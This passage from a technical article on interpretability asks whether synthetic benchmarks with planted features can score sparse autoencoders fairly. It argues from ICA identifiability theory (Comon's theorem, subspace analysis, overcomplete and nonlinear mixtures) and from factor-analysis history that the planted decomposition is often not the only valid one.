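# Non-unique ground truth: planted features that admit equivalent decompositions

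## Planted features and how their recovery is scored

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this work treats the network's internal states as combinations of simpler parts, called features, and uses an algorithm to find them. Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so researchers often test the algorithm on artificial data. They pick some features, generate data from them, run the algorithm and measure how many of the picked features it recovers. This test treats the picked features as the only correct description of the data. Many kinds of data have other, equally good descriptions, and an algorithm that returns one of these can fail the test.

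### Activations and their features

Each layer of a language model turns every word or word fragment it processes into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called an activation. An activation is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The individual numbers mostly do not track single concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that activate in several unrelated contexts, which is called polysemanticity. One possible cause it gives is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space instead of its own neuron.

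A 256-dimensional space can hold at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are active on any one input, the small overlaps between their directions cause little interference, so the network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Under this view, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, such as 3 times one direction plus 0.5 times another, with zero weight on the thousands of others. The interpreter's job is to recover both the directions and the weights from the activations alone.

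All this is a hypothesis about real networks. Training leaves no record of which directions count as features, and finding a plausible meaning for a direction doesn't prove that it is one. With planted features, the hypothesis is true because the experimenter built the features in.

### The generator

The standard recipe for a synthetic activation x is

x = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ

where the dᵢ are the planted features, each a direction of length 1, and the cᵢ are coefficients, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, set out the usual way to draw the coefficients. For each feature the program tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability pᵢ. On tails, cᵢ is zero. On heads, the program draws cᵢ from a normal distribution and replaces a negative draw with zero. The directions are random too, since random directions in a large space are nearly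 at right angles anyway.

Experimenters vary the number of features, the number of dimensions and the rules for which features are active. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, plant 16 features in 8 dimensions and make exactly three active on every input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, plant 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, each active with probability 0.00625, so that 20 are active on average. The main data set of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of them belong to trees, where a child feature ("golden retriever") can be active only if its parent ("dog") is. In every version the experimenter keeps the planted directions and coefficients and can compare either with the algorithm's output.

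### The sparse autoencoder

The algorithm on trial is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with a single hidden layer. Its encoder computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

where E is a matrix of learned weights, b a learned offset, and ReLU the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent. The decoder then rebuilds the input as

x̂ = Wz + b′

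The columns of W are the atoms w₁, w₂ and so on, which together make up the dictionary. Apart from the offset b′, the decoder has the same form as the generator, a weighted sum of directions, so one can hope the atoms will end up equal to the planted features.

Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small, averaged over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the experimenter chooses. This penalty pushes most latents to zero on most inputs. Experimenters usually hold the atoms at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the atoms longer and the activations smaller.

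A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and sets the others to zero, which caps L0, the number of active latents, at k without a penalty term. Among newer designs, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, and a Matryoshka SAE trains each of several nested subsets of its latents to reconstruct the input on its own.

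None of these losses includes the planted directions, so an SAE recovers them only if the atoms that make its loss small happen to be the planted ones. A small loss is weak evidence of that. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations of real language models while holding either the atoms or the encoder at or near random values. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for fully trained ones, and scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90. The usual measurements on real models therefore barely distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one. With planted data, one can compare the atoms directly with the planted directions.

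### The 2022 interim report

Scoring SAEs this way goes back to a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They planted 512 features in 256 dimensions and let about five fire at a time, with coefficients between 0 and 1. To make the data more like a real network's, they made some features more frequent than others and some pairs more likely to fire together. They then trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and measured how close the nearest atom came to each planted feature.

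With a penalty coefficient between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder's atoms matched the planted features almost completely, for dictionaries from one to eight times the size of the planted set. Those values do not carry over to other set-ups because the penalty was divided by the number of atoms, a choice Sharkey later regretted. With too small a penalty, the autoencoder still reconstructed the data well but recovered the features badly. The close match somewhat surprised the three researchers, who had thought it quite possible that the autoencoder would find features that helped reconstruct the data but had little to do with the planted ones.

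The same report tried the method on a small six-layer language model, but the plots looked so different that the researchers could not tell whether they had found the features. Sharkey later attributed this mostly to too little training, and Huben and colleagues applied the method to language models with more success. To choose a dictionary size without knowing the ground truth, the report's researchers compared dictionaries from separate training runs, assuming that a dictionary has "only one way to be right". This assumption worked well on their toy data, but it is false for some other data.

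### The scores

All the scores on directions start from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Conjecture's score, mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), is the highest cosine similarity between a planted feature and any atom, averaged over the planted features. It is still in use in 2026. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, applies it to dictionaries from separate training runs and compares the result with the score of random dictionaries, which is well above zero.

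A coarser variant counts a planted feature as recovered if its highest cosine similarity passes a threshold, often 0.9, and reports the share recovered. Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8.

In both of these scores a single atom can serve as the best match for several planted features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) forbids this. It pairs planted features with atoms one to one, chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs:

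MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)|, summed over the matched pairs (i, j)

Here n is the number of planted features or the number of atoms, whichever is smaller. The absolute value lets an atom that points exactly opposite to a planted feature count as a match. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best pairing without trying them all. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took the score from independent component analysis, an older field concerned with recovering independent signals from their mixtures.

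In that older field, MCC usually compares activations, and the shared name causes some confusion. One records each planted coefficient and each latent's activation over many inputs, correlates every planted series with every learned one, and then matches and averages as before. O'Neill and colleagues compute both versions because each tests a different half of the SAE. Comparing directions tests the decoder's atoms, while comparing activations tests whether the encoder turns the right latents on by the right amounts. According to *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), researchers customarily treat a high MCC on synthetic data as evidence that the method has recovered the true factors, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling.

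F1 measures whether a latent fires on the right inputs, regardless of how strongly it fires. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which its planted feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's active inputs on which the latent fires. With P for precision and R for recall, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with its most similar planted feature and average F1 over the latents. On their benchmark, the best SAE reaches about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reach 0.97, so the activations contain enough information for a higher score.

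A small case shows how far the scores can differ on one dictionary. Let the planted features be the three axes of ordinary space, d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1). Suppose an SAE has learned the atoms w₁ = (0.85, 0.53, 0), w₂ = (0, 0, 1) and w₃ = (0, 0.28, 0.96), all of length 1 up to rounding. The cosines are then:

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| d₂ | 0.53 | 0 | 0.28 |
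| d₃ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The highest values in the three rows are 0.85, 0.53 and 1.00, so MMCS is 0.79. The SAE recovers one of the three features at a threshold of 0.9 and two at 0.8. MCC is lower than MMCS because it matches each atom to at most one feature, and w₁ is the best atom for both d₁ and d₂. The best pairing matches w₁ to d₁, w₃ to d₂ and w₂ to d₃, for a total of 0.85 + 0.28 + 1.00 = 2.13 and an MCC of 0.71.

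Scores on activations depend on the inputs. Suppose d₁ is active on 20 of 100 inputs, and the first latent fires on all 20 and on 10 more where d₂ is active without d₁. For d₁, the latent's recall is 1, its precision is 20/30, and its F1 is 0.80. If every activation is either 0 or 1, its correlation with d₁ is 0.76. Its cosine with d₁ is 0.85.

### What a low score can mean

Low scores on planted data are common. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory, and from experiments with 20 planted features, that SAEs generally fail to recover the full set unless the features are extremely sparse. Scores also depend heavily on the SAE's design. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions and got an MCC on directions of 0.97 from a TopK SAE and 0.63 from a standard one. In the simpler of two tests by Korznikov and colleagues, where all features were equally frequent,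 TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. With realistic, very unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9% while explaining about 71% of the variance.

A low score, such as 0.63 or three in 3,200, measures only how far an SAE is from the planted answer. The method may have failed, but an SAE can end up far from that answer for very different reasons.

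The planted basis may be *undetermined*, meaning that another decomposition fits the data and the stated assumptions equally well and differs from the planted one by more than order and scale. For example, if two planted features are at right angles and both are active on every input, with coefficients drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the activations form a round cloud in a plane, with no preferred axes. An algorithm that returns axes turned by 45 degrees describes the data perfectly. The cosine between each planted feature and its closest returned axis is still 0.71, and more data or longer training would not raise it except by luck.

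The data may also single out the planted basis while the method's loss is lowest at a different one. The planted basis is then *suboptimal* for that method, even though it is correct. A reader of the Conjecture report worked out a tiny instance with one latent, a true coefficient of 2, and a loss equal to the squared error plus the size of the guess. The right answer, 2, gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, while a guess of 1.5 gives the minimum, 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. The penalty here distorts only the size, which cosine similarity ignores, but the directions can move too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately train SAEs with 4,096 latents on their 16,384 planted features, since SAEs for real models are probably too narrow as well. They argue that with so few atoms, squared error favors atoms that mix several planted features over atoms that match one each.

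Finally, the method may have *missed* a planted answer that is both determined and optimal. Training can stall in a poor solution, or the encoder can be too simple for its task. O'Neill and colleagues prove that the encoder is too simple in a setting where every activation has exactly one sufficiently sparse code. In their experiments, the encoder maps an 8-dimensional input linearly to 16 latents, so before the nonlinearity the latent values can cover only an 8-dimensional slice of the 16-dimensional space of codes. No fixed function applied to each latent separately can turn that slice into all the correct sparse codes. A slower procedure that searches for the best code for each input does not have this limit.

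An oracle dictionary helps to distinguish a planted basis that the SAE missed from one that is suboptimal under the loss. The experimenter sets the atoms to the planted features by hand, searches for the latent activations that give the lowest loss with those atoms, and compares that loss with the trained SAE's. If the trained SAE has the lower loss, the planted basis is suboptimal and better training will not recover it. If the oracle has the lower loss, the SAE has missed a better solution, although a third dictionary might have a lower loss than either. The comparison cannot show whether a basis is undetermined, because the loss can favour one of two decompositions that fit the data equally well. Settling that question requires a mathematical argument about the generator.

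## Linear mixtures: what independence determines

Decades before sparse autoencoders, statisticians worked out most of the conditions under which data from a linear generator determine the planted basis. Their main assumption was that the coefficients are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others.

### Identifiability up to a class

A generator has parameters, such as the planted directions and the distributions of their coefficients. Write θ for a full set of parameters and P(θ) for the distribution of the data they produce. The model is identifiable if

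P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂

so that different parameters never give the same data distribution. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out, this is a property of the model and not of any method for estimating it.

They give a simulated coin as an example of a model without this property. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the coin shows heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the coin shows heads 69% of the time both with μ = 1 and σ = 2 and with μ = 3 and σ = 6. Enough tosses will give the ratio as precisely as one likes, but they will never distinguish these two settings.

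The coin model is still identifiable up to a class of changes, namely multiplying μ and σ by the same positive number. In general, a model is identifiable up to a class G if

P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₂ = g(θ₁) for some change g in G

The smaller the class, the more the data determine.

For planted features, write the standard recipe as x = As. The columns of the matrix A are the planted directions, and the vector s holds their coefficients, which this older literature calls sources. Any invertible matrix M gives another way to build the same x, because

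x = As = (AM)(M⁻¹s)

The columns of AM are new directions and the entries of M⁻¹s are their coefficients. Without assumptions about s, this second decomposition is as good as the planted one. Each assumption rules out some choices of M, and the remaining choices give the class of equivalent decompositions.

| Changes that remain | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | The line along which each feature points, but not the features' order, length or sign |
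| Rotation within blocks | The space that each group of features spans, but not the axes inside it |
| Any invertible linear map | Only the space that all the features span together |

Permutation and rescaling do little harm, but the other two classes allow decompositions that look quite different from the planted one.

### The rotation that whitening leaves

Suppose there are as many sources as dimensions, A is invertible, and the sources are independent with mean zero. Since nobody can determine their scale anyway, one can set every source's variance to 1 and let the lengths of A's columns carry the scale. The covariance matrix of the data is then

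C = AAᵀ

Many different matrices A give the same C. If A has columns (2, 1) and (0, 1), the two observed coordinates have variances 4 and 2 and covariance 2. Multiplying A by a 45-degree rotation gives columns (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 0), which produce the same variances and covariance.

Whitening uses up all the information in C. It replaces x with z = C^(−1/2)x, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In terms of the sources, z = Qs with Q = C^(−1/2)A, and

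QQᵀ = C^(−1/2)AAᵀC^(−1/2) = I

so Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. With 10 sources, A has 100 unknown entries and C supplies 55 distinct numbers, which leaves 45 unknowns in the rotation. Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, describes whitening as cutting the number of unknowns roughly in half.

If the sources are Gaussian, that is, normally distributed, nothing in the data can supply the other half. The joint density of n independent standard Gaussian sources is

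p(s) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2)

The density of s depends only on the length of s, which a rotation does not change. Qs therefore has the same distribution as s for every rotation Q, and its coordinates are again independent. This is the n-dimensional version of the round cloud in the earlier two-feature example.

### Two uniform sources

Other distributions behave differently. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that the data points fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on one corner and gives the coordinates

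y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

When y₁ is at its maximum of 1.41, the point is in the right-hand corner and y₂ must be 0. When y₁ is 0, y₂ can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41. So the value of y₁ carries information about y₂, even though the two are uncorrelated.

The dependence does appear in the correlation between y₁² and y₂², which is −3/7, or about −0.43. For a rotation by any angle θ, the covariance of the squares is −(1/15) sin²(2θ). It is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation just swaps the sources or flips their signs. We can therefore find the original axes by rotating the whitened data until the squares are uncorrelated. With Gaussian sources, the squares are uncorrelated at every angle, so this method cannot identify the axes. Lecture slides by Cardoso (2020) show scatter plots of both cases, in which a rotation visibly changes the uniform data but not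 the Gaussian data.

Many algorithms for independent component analysis (ICA) find the original sources by searching for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. This works because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Excess kurtosis, which measures the weight in a distribution's tails, is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform source and −0.6 for the mixture y₁. Sparse coefficients are much further from Gaussian, with large positive excess kurtosis. For example, a coefficient that is zero on 99% of inputs and standard normal on the rest has an excess kurtosis of 297.

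### The Darmois–Skitovich theorem and Comon's result

The general result rests on a theorem that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved in the 1950s. Take independent sources s₁, …, sₙ and form two weighted sums of them:

y₁ = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ and y₂ = b₁s₁ + … + bₙsₙ

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, then every source that appears in both sums (aᵢ and bᵢ both nonzero) is Gaussian.

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) uses this theorem to show when ICA recovers the sources. Let x = As, where A is invertible and the sources s are independent, with at most one Gaussian. For any matrix B that makes the entries of y = Bx independent, those entries are the original sources, up to order and scale.

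To prove this, let M = BA, so that y = Ms, and scale the sources and the entries of y to variance 1. M is then a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular. If the column for a non-Gaussian source had two nonzero entries, that source would appear in two entries of y, and by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem it would have to be Gaussian. Each such column therefore has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Since the columns are perpendicular, these entries all lie in different rows. If there is one Gaussian source, its column is perpendicular to all the others, so its only nonzero entry is in the remaining row. M can therefore only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

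The same argument also applies when several sources are Gaussian. If four of ten sources are Gaussian, the columns of the other six still have one nonzero entry each, while the Gaussian columns can form any rotation in the remaining four rows. The data determine the six non-Gaussian directions and the four-dimensional space that the Gaussian directions span, but no axes within that space.

*Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2004) replaced the Darmois–Skitovich theorem with a more direct argument, and Hyvärinen and colleagues give a similar one. If variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is diagonal. Rotating the variables by Q turns the Hessian H into QHQᵀ. If the rotated variables are also independent, QHQᵀ is diagonal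 too. When the diagonal entries of H all differ at some point, only reorderings and sign flips keep it diagonal. For standard Gaussian sources, H is −I everywhere, so every rotation leaves it unchanged.

This version requires smooth densities, so it excludes coefficients that are often exactly zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the proof also works with characteristic functions, the Fourier transforms of the distributions. Eriksson and Visa Koivunen later removed Comon's requirement of finite variances and proved that his conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

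In a synthetic benchmark with no more features than dimensions, the data determine the planted basis up to order and scale if the planted directions are linearly independent and the program decides independently whether each feature is active. The theorem does not cover generators that make exactly three features active on every input, or that activate a child only with its parent, because the coefficients then depend on each other. The data may still determine the basis in those cases, but proving it requires a different argument. The theorem also does not guarantee that an SAE will find the basis, since the SAE's loss does not measure independence and its L1 penalty can be lower on rotated axes.

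### Independence between blocks

Some planted features depend on each other. A position on a circle, for example, takes two coordinates, s₁ = cos φ and s₂ = sin φ, whose squares always add up to 1. If all angles φ are equally likely, rotating the axes only adds a constant to φ, so the data have the same distribution after any rotation. Comon's theorem does not apply here because the coordinates, although non-Gaussian, are not independent. An experimenter who plants them as two separate features is therefore planting a plane with an arbitrary choice of axes.

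Independent subspace analysis deals with such data by assuming independence only between groups, or blocks, of sources. Cardoso proposed the idea in 1998 under the name multidimensional ICA. In 2000, Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied a version of it to patches of natural images. In their model, the density of a block depends only on its length,

√(s₁² + … + sₖ²)

so a rotation inside the block changes nothing. The meaningful output is the length, which measures how strongly the block as a whole is active.

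Without assumptions about the structure inside a block, any invertible linear map within it gives an equally good decomposition. After whitening, only rotations remain. Independence between blocks does determine the space of each block, as Theis (2004) proved in *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis* using a vector version of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem.

Independence alone does not determine the block sizes, because the whole of x can always be treated as a single block, and merging two independent blocks gives another valid block. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the decomposition is unique once every block is irreducible, meaning that no block can be split into smaller independent parts. *Towards a General Independent Subspace Analysis* (Theis, 2006) allows unknown block sizes and more than one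 Gaussian source.

A determined block is still a useful result. In the circle example, the data determine the plane and each point's distance from the origin, leaving open only where the angle starts and in which direction it increases. They do not support calling any particular axis in the plane a feature.

### More sources than sensors

Under superposition there are more features than dimensions. A close equivalent in the ICA literature is a recording with more sources than sensors, such as three speakers and two microphones. The matrix A then has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse.

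With fewer sensors than sources, the data no longer determine the source values. For example, three sources in a plane might have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), ignoring length. The observation x = (1, 1) could then come from the source values (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Even someone who knew the three directions exactly could not tell which values produced x without a further assumption, such as that few sources are active at once.

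The data can still determine the directions themselves. Suppose each of the three sources is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others. At least one source is active on 27.1% of inputs, and exactly one is active on about 90% of those. The data points with exactly one active source fall on three lines through the origin, one for each planted direction, and these lines are visible in a plot of the data.

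Eriksson and Koivunen proved that if the sources are independent, none is Gaussian, and no two directions are parallel, then the data determine all the directions up to order and scale, even if the sources are not sparse. Two sensors are enough for any number of sources. The theorem has to exclude parallel directions because two sources with parallel directions produce the same data as a single source equal to a weighted sum of the two.

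They distinguish this property from separability and uniqueness. A model is separable if a linear map can recover the source values, which requires at least as many sensors as sources. It is unique if the data determine both the directions and the distribution of each source. Uniqueness is possible with fewer sensors than sources, but it needs extra conditions. One set of conditions, which includes finite variances, covers up to 220 sources with ten sensors. If the distributions are known, one can still compute the most probable source values for a given observation.

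With fewer sensors than sources, a single Gaussian source can make the directions undetermined. To see how, let u₁ and u₂ be independent non-Gaussian variables, and let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be independent standard Gaussian ones. These two sets of sources give the same data:

| Direction | Source in the first set | Direction | Source in the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | u₁ + √3 g₁ | (1, 0) | u₁ |
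| (0, 1) | u₂ | (0, 1) | u₂ + √0.75 g₂ |
| (1, 1) | g₃ | (2, 0.5) | g₃ |

In both sets, the Gaussian parts together have variance 4 in the first coordinate, variance 1 in the second, and covariance 1. These values fully determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so the data distributions are identical even though the third direction differs. Each set has only one Gaussian source, which Comon's theorem would allow if there were three sensors.

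Many synthetic benchmarks avoid this problem because their coefficients are mostly zero and therefore far from Gaussian. For example, if Korznikov and colleagues drew their coefficients independently, their data determine all 3,200 planted directions. In that case, equivalent decompositions cannot explain why BatchTopK recovered only three of them in the simpler test, and the cause must be the loss, the encoder or the training.

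The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the data distribution, which would take unlimited data. When many sources contribute to each sensor, their sum is nearly Gaussian, and the small departures that reveal the directions are hard to measure. Eriksson links the practical limits to how fast such sums approach a Gaussian, and leaves open how many sources one could identify in practice. The theorem also assumes there is no noise. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that noise and the larger number of components are the only real differences between ICA and a probabilistic version of dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs.

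### Armstrong's metal boxes

Psychologists ran into the rotation problem in factor analysis long before ICA existed. Factor analysis models measurements, such as scores on mental tests, as weighted sums of a few hidden factors plus noise. The weights are called loadings. Preacher and MacCallum (2003) explain in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine* that infinitely many sets of loadings account for the variances and covariances equally well. Researchers choose among them by rotating the factors towards what the psychologist Louis Thurstone called simple structure, in which each factor has high loadings on its own group of measurements and low loadings elsewhere. They prefer this structure because it is easier to interpret, but the covariances do not support it over any other rotation.

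Armstrong (1967) tested factor analysis on planted factors in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*. His fictional analyst, Tom Swift, receives 63 solid metal boxes and measures 11 properties of each. Five are the planted factors: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six follow from those five: volume, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length and internal diagonal. Armstrong drew thickness and width as random integers from 1 to 4, with width at least as large as thickness. Length was a random integer from 1 to 6, at least as large as width. He used nine real metals, with seven boxes of each.

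Swift extracts principal components, the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, and keeps those that explain more variance than a single measurement does. He then rotates them, keeping them at right angles. Three factors come out, and together they explain 90.7% of the variance. He names them from the measurements with loadings above 0.70:

| Swift's name | Measurements with high loadings |
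|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, edge length |
| Intensity | Density, cost per pound |
| Shortness | Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area |

Allowing a fourth factor separates thickness, width and length, but density and cost per pound stay together. When Swift allows a fifth, no measurement has a high loading on it. He then extends the study to 20 measurements, adding properties such as hardness and melting point. He names the five resulting factors impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

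Armstrong concluded that factor analysis cannot be trusted to produce a theory when the researcher starts without one. Preacher and MacCallum blamed Swift's choices instead. His rotation kept the factors uncorrelated, but Armstrong's rules for drawing the boxes made the planted dimensions correlated. In a simulation of 10,000 boxes, Preacher and MacCallum found correlations of 0.60 between thickness and width, 0.37 between width and length, and 0.22 between thickness and length. Swift's rotation had therefore ruled out the planted answer before he looked at the data. He also chose his measurements poorly, since cost per pound affected only one of them and density only two.

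Armstrong's data were no longer available, so Preacher and MacCallum worked from a reconstructed correlation matrix. Applying Swift's procedure to it gave nearly the same three factors. They then used a proper factor model, standard tests for the number of factors, and a rotation that lets factors correlate. This gave four factors that matched thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost per pound.

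The repair supports their criticism, but it does not recover all five planted factors. Density and cost depend only on the metal, so the 63 boxes contain nine pairs of values for them, and the two are strongly correlated. Preacher and MacCallum also chose between four and five factors partly by which solution was easier to interpret, and they knew the planted answer. Armstrong's warning about explained variance still holds, since Swift's three factors were wrong even though they explained 90.7% of the variance.

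A further problem is that five of the 11 measurements are nonlinear functions of the planted factors. Volume, for example, is the product of thickness, width and length, and no rotation can undo a product. Taking logarithms would turn volume and weight into sums, but not surface area. In general, undoing nonlinear mixtures takes a nonlinear method, and independence alone does not determine their sources.

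## Nonlinear mixtures and the extra information they need

Comon's theorem applies only to linear mixtures. Nonlinear ICA replaces the matrix A with a function f that only has to be smooth and invertible:

x = f(s)

The sources s are still independent, and there are still as many of them as observed coordinates. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that this problem always has infinitely many solutions and how to construct families of them. In *Publications*, Hyvärinen summarizes their 1999 journal paper as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique" if the data have no temporal structure.

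Some of this freedom does little harm. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, then any function of s₁ alone is independent of any function of s₂ alone, so independence cannot determine the scale on which to measure a source. As Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, one can at best recover the sources up to their order and an invertible function applied to each. Even these mild ambiguities affect the scores. If a planted source is uniform between −1 and 1 and an algorithm returns its cube, the two have a correlation of only 0.92, although the cube contains all the information in the source.

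The remaining solutions do real damage, because each of their outputs mixes several sources.

### The Darmois construction

In 1952 Darmois, whose theorem with Skitovich underlies linear ICA, published a way to turn any two continuous variables into an independent pair. It uses the cumulative distribution function F(x₁), which is the probability that the first coordinate is at most x₁. The new pair is

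z₁ = F(x₁) and z₂ = F(x₂ | x₁)

where F(x₂ | x₁) is the same kind of probability for the second coordinate, computed only among data points that share the value x₁. In other words, z₂ is the rank of x₂ among those points, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Whatever x₁ is, these ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Knowing x₁, or z₁, therefore tells us nothing about z₂.

*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the higher-dimensional version as a generalization of Gram–Schmidt, the procedure that makes vectors perpendicular one at a time. Each coordinate is replaced by its rank among the points that have the same values for all earlier coordinates. The construction never uses f or the sources, and Gresele and colleagues note that it produces independent outputs even if the sources were dependent.

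For an example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. When x₁ is at most 1, the construction gives

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and z₂ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂)

When x₁ is above 1, the formulas are z₁ = 1 − (2 − x₁)²/2 and z₂ = (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/(2 − x₁). They change at 1 because the density of a uniform source drops abruptly to zero at the ends of its range. Below 1, z₁ depends on the sum of the two sources and z₂ on the second source's share of that sum, so neither is a function of one source alone.

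Rotating the data before applying the construction gives a different independent pair. A clockwise rotation by 45 degrees replaces the coordinates with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2, while an anticlockwise one gives (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. For three data points, the results are:

| Planted sources | Data | z without rotation | z after 45° clockwise | z after 45° anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
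| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.32, 0.75) | (0.45, 0.80) | (0.20, 0.60) |
| (0.6, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.32, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.20) |
| (0.1, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.08, 0.75) | (0.12, 0.86) | (0.10, 0.30) |

The anticlockwise rotation returns the planted sources, because its first coordinate is s₁/√2. But over the whole data set, all three versions of z have the same distribution, with two independent variables uniform between 0 and 1. Someone who has only the data cannot tell which version matches the planted sources. The mixing in this example is linear, so the ambiguity arises only because the analyst allows nonlinear solutions. An analyst who knew the mixing was linear could apply Comon's theorem and find the planted sources.

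Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the same trick works after any smooth, invertible transformation of the data, so almost any function of the data can serve as one of the independent components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that each observed variable would count as a source if independence were the only criterion. Knowing how the sources are distributed does not help either, because a further function of each output can turn its uniform distribution into that of a true source.

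### Rotation by way of a Gaussian

Another family of false solutions starts from the correct sources. Gresele and colleagues describe a map that converts each source into a standard Gaussian variable, rotates the result, and converts each coordinate back to the original distribution. The rotation does not change the joint distribution of the Gaussians, so the final coordinates have the same joint distribution as the sources.

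The uniform sources (0.2, 0.6) from earlier correspond to the Gaussian values (−0.84, 0.25). Rotating these clockwise by 45 degrees gives (−0.42, 0.77), and converting back gives (0.34, 0.78). Over the whole data set, each new coordinate has an absolute correlation of 0.69 with each planted source, so the MCC on activations is 0.69, even though the new sources explain the data perfectly.

A nonlinear method can make any continuous source Gaussian, so non-Gaussian sources no longer offer the protection they gave under linear mixing.

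### Twelve thousand models

Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem while working on disentanglement, the attempt to learn representations in which each coordinate tracks one factor of the data, such as the size or colour of an object in an image. Many of their methods were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE models the data as hidden variables transformed by a neural network. The hidden variables have a simple fixed distribution, usually independent Gaussians.

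Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any fixed distribution with independent coordinates, infinitely many transformations mix all the coordinates and leave the distribution unchanged. A network can compensate for such a transformation and still produce the same data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with known factors. The random seed and the tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good runs without the true labels.

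Some runs did score well. The theorem allows a network to find the planted factors, but it means that a good fit to the data is no evidence that the network has found them.

### Restricting the mixing function

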